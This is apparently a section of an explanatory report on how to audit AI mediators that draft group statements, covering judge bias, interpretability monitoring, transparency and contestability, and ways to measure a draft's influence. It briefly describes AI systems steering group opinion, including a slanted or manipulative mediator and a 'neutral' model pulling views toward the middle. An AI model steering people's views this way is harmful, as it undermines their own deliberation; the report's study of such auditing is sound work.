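Even for labeling, the auditor should run an AI judge several times and check a sample of its labels against human ones on the topic at hand. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that AI judges give inconsistent ratings when they rate the same text again, and that how well they can replace people varies greatly between datasets. When the judge compares two drafts, swapping their order will expose the position bias that *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* measured.

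### Looking inside the model

Tessler and colleagues propose monitoring mediators continuously with interpretability tools. They use the term broadly, to include their own analysis of how much weight statements give to majorities and minorities. In the narrower sense, these tools examine a model's internal activity, and they might distinguish an objection that the mediator never registered from one that it registered but left out. Fixing the first problem would mean improving how the mediator reads opinions, while fixing the second would mean changing what the system selects for.

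*Silent Dissent* (2026) gives some reason to think that a mediator's influence could be measured by looking inside the model. AI agents in its experiments debated a question, and some switched to the answer of a unanimous majority. In three of four models, the researchers could still detect the premise behind the original answer inside agents that had switched. But strengthening that premise internally brought the original answer back only in the Qwen models, so detecting an idea doesn't prove that it affects what the model writes. None of the agents was mediating between people, and the method requires access to the model's internals, which companies with closed models rarely give to outsiders.

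### Who should run the audit, and what they need

The company behind a mediator and the organizer who chose it both have an interest in a favorable result, but only they can randomize drafts and log what happens. It would be sensible for the organizer to run the trial and for outside researchers to specify the analysis in advance and carry it out. Outsiders can run the tests that examine only the drafts, if they have the materials. The Grok audit relied on X publishing its prompt template, and Mahajan's audit relied on Canada releasing the responses under an open license.

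At a minimum, organizers should publish the prompts, the exact model version and settings, the original opinions in the order the model read them, and every draft, including the rejected ones. Readers need the rejected drafts to tell whether a bias in the winning draft came from the selection, because the pool was balanced, or from the writing, because the whole pool favored one side. In a small panel, opinions can identify their authors, so members may prefer to have auditors read them in confidence. Mahajan also proposes that governments publish coverage figures with every consultation report and give participants a page for checking how the summary treated their own response.

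*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes giving members the right to challenge any clause that misrepresents them. Each member could make three challenges per round, and those from underrepresented clusters could make more.

In *Rules Before Oracles*, Syed, Zanker and Silaghi (2026) accept that AI mediators can find common ground. But they argue that no amount of checking makes a mediator fit for a binding process if nobody can reconstruct its reasoning, just as an accurate vote count would be unfit if nobody could audit it. They set seven criteria, including that anyone can reproduce a result, that participants can contest it, and that the system doesn't interpret the text. They propose instead a published rule that chooses which arguments voters see, using endorsements and links that mark one argument as supporting or rebutting another.

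In about 17,000 simulated runs, the rule's selections covered a share of the available reasons only 0.035 below the maximum possible. On that measure, though, the rule did no better than random selection when everyone gave proper reasons. It also only selects arguments, so a group that needs a joint statement would still need a drafter. Syed and colleagues' case is strongest where the result is binding. A panel that only advises a council can accept a less transparent mediator, because the council can ignore the panel's advice.

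Enríquez and colleagues point out that a manipulative system could be fully transparent about how it works and still undermine deliberation. For example, publishing a slanted prompt lets others find the slant, but it doesn't stop the draft from influencing the members who read it.

### The dispute over a neutral baseline

An auditor needs some idea of an unbiased draft before calling one biased. Suppose a panel's members, on average, want to give parks 70 percent of a fund. A draft that proposes 70 reflects their opinions, while one that proposes 50 takes the middle of the scale, and either could be called neutral. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) reports simulations in which a language model told to be neutral pulled groups with strong views toward the middle. That may be a welcome check on an echo chamber, but it can also steer a group away from a view it holds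 for good reasons.

Groups without a draft are an imperfect baseline because the first person to speak may influence them instead. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose judging influence against a process that people already consider fair. They use deliberative polls as the standard and test whether a model changes opinions in the same direction. In their experiment, 4,088 people in the United States each chatted with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three-quarters discussed policy proposals from earlier polls, and the rest, a control group, discussed travel.

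Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain it in the policy chats, and there was no such association in the control group. The standard deviation of opinion fell by 0.13 in the polls but rose by about 0.1 after the chats, although the difference from the control group wasn't statistically significant. A model can therefore match the standard on the direction in which opinion moves without matching it on the change in spread.

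These were private conversations, so the result doesn't apply directly to group drafts. Hewitt and colleagues concede that no process is free of bias, since somebody has to choose what goes into a poll's briefing materials. They add that a model might sometimes influence people for the better in ways a poll would not, and they advise against training models to match the polls.

A randomized trial can measure a draft's influence without agreement on which draft is neutral. Suppose comparable panels settle on 68 percent after reading a draft that proposes 70, and on 60 percent after reading one that proposes 50. The anchoring index is the difference between the panels' outcomes divided by the difference between the proposals, which is 8/20, or 0.4. People who disagree about neutrality can accept that figure, and they need a baseline only to decide which draft the next panel should read.
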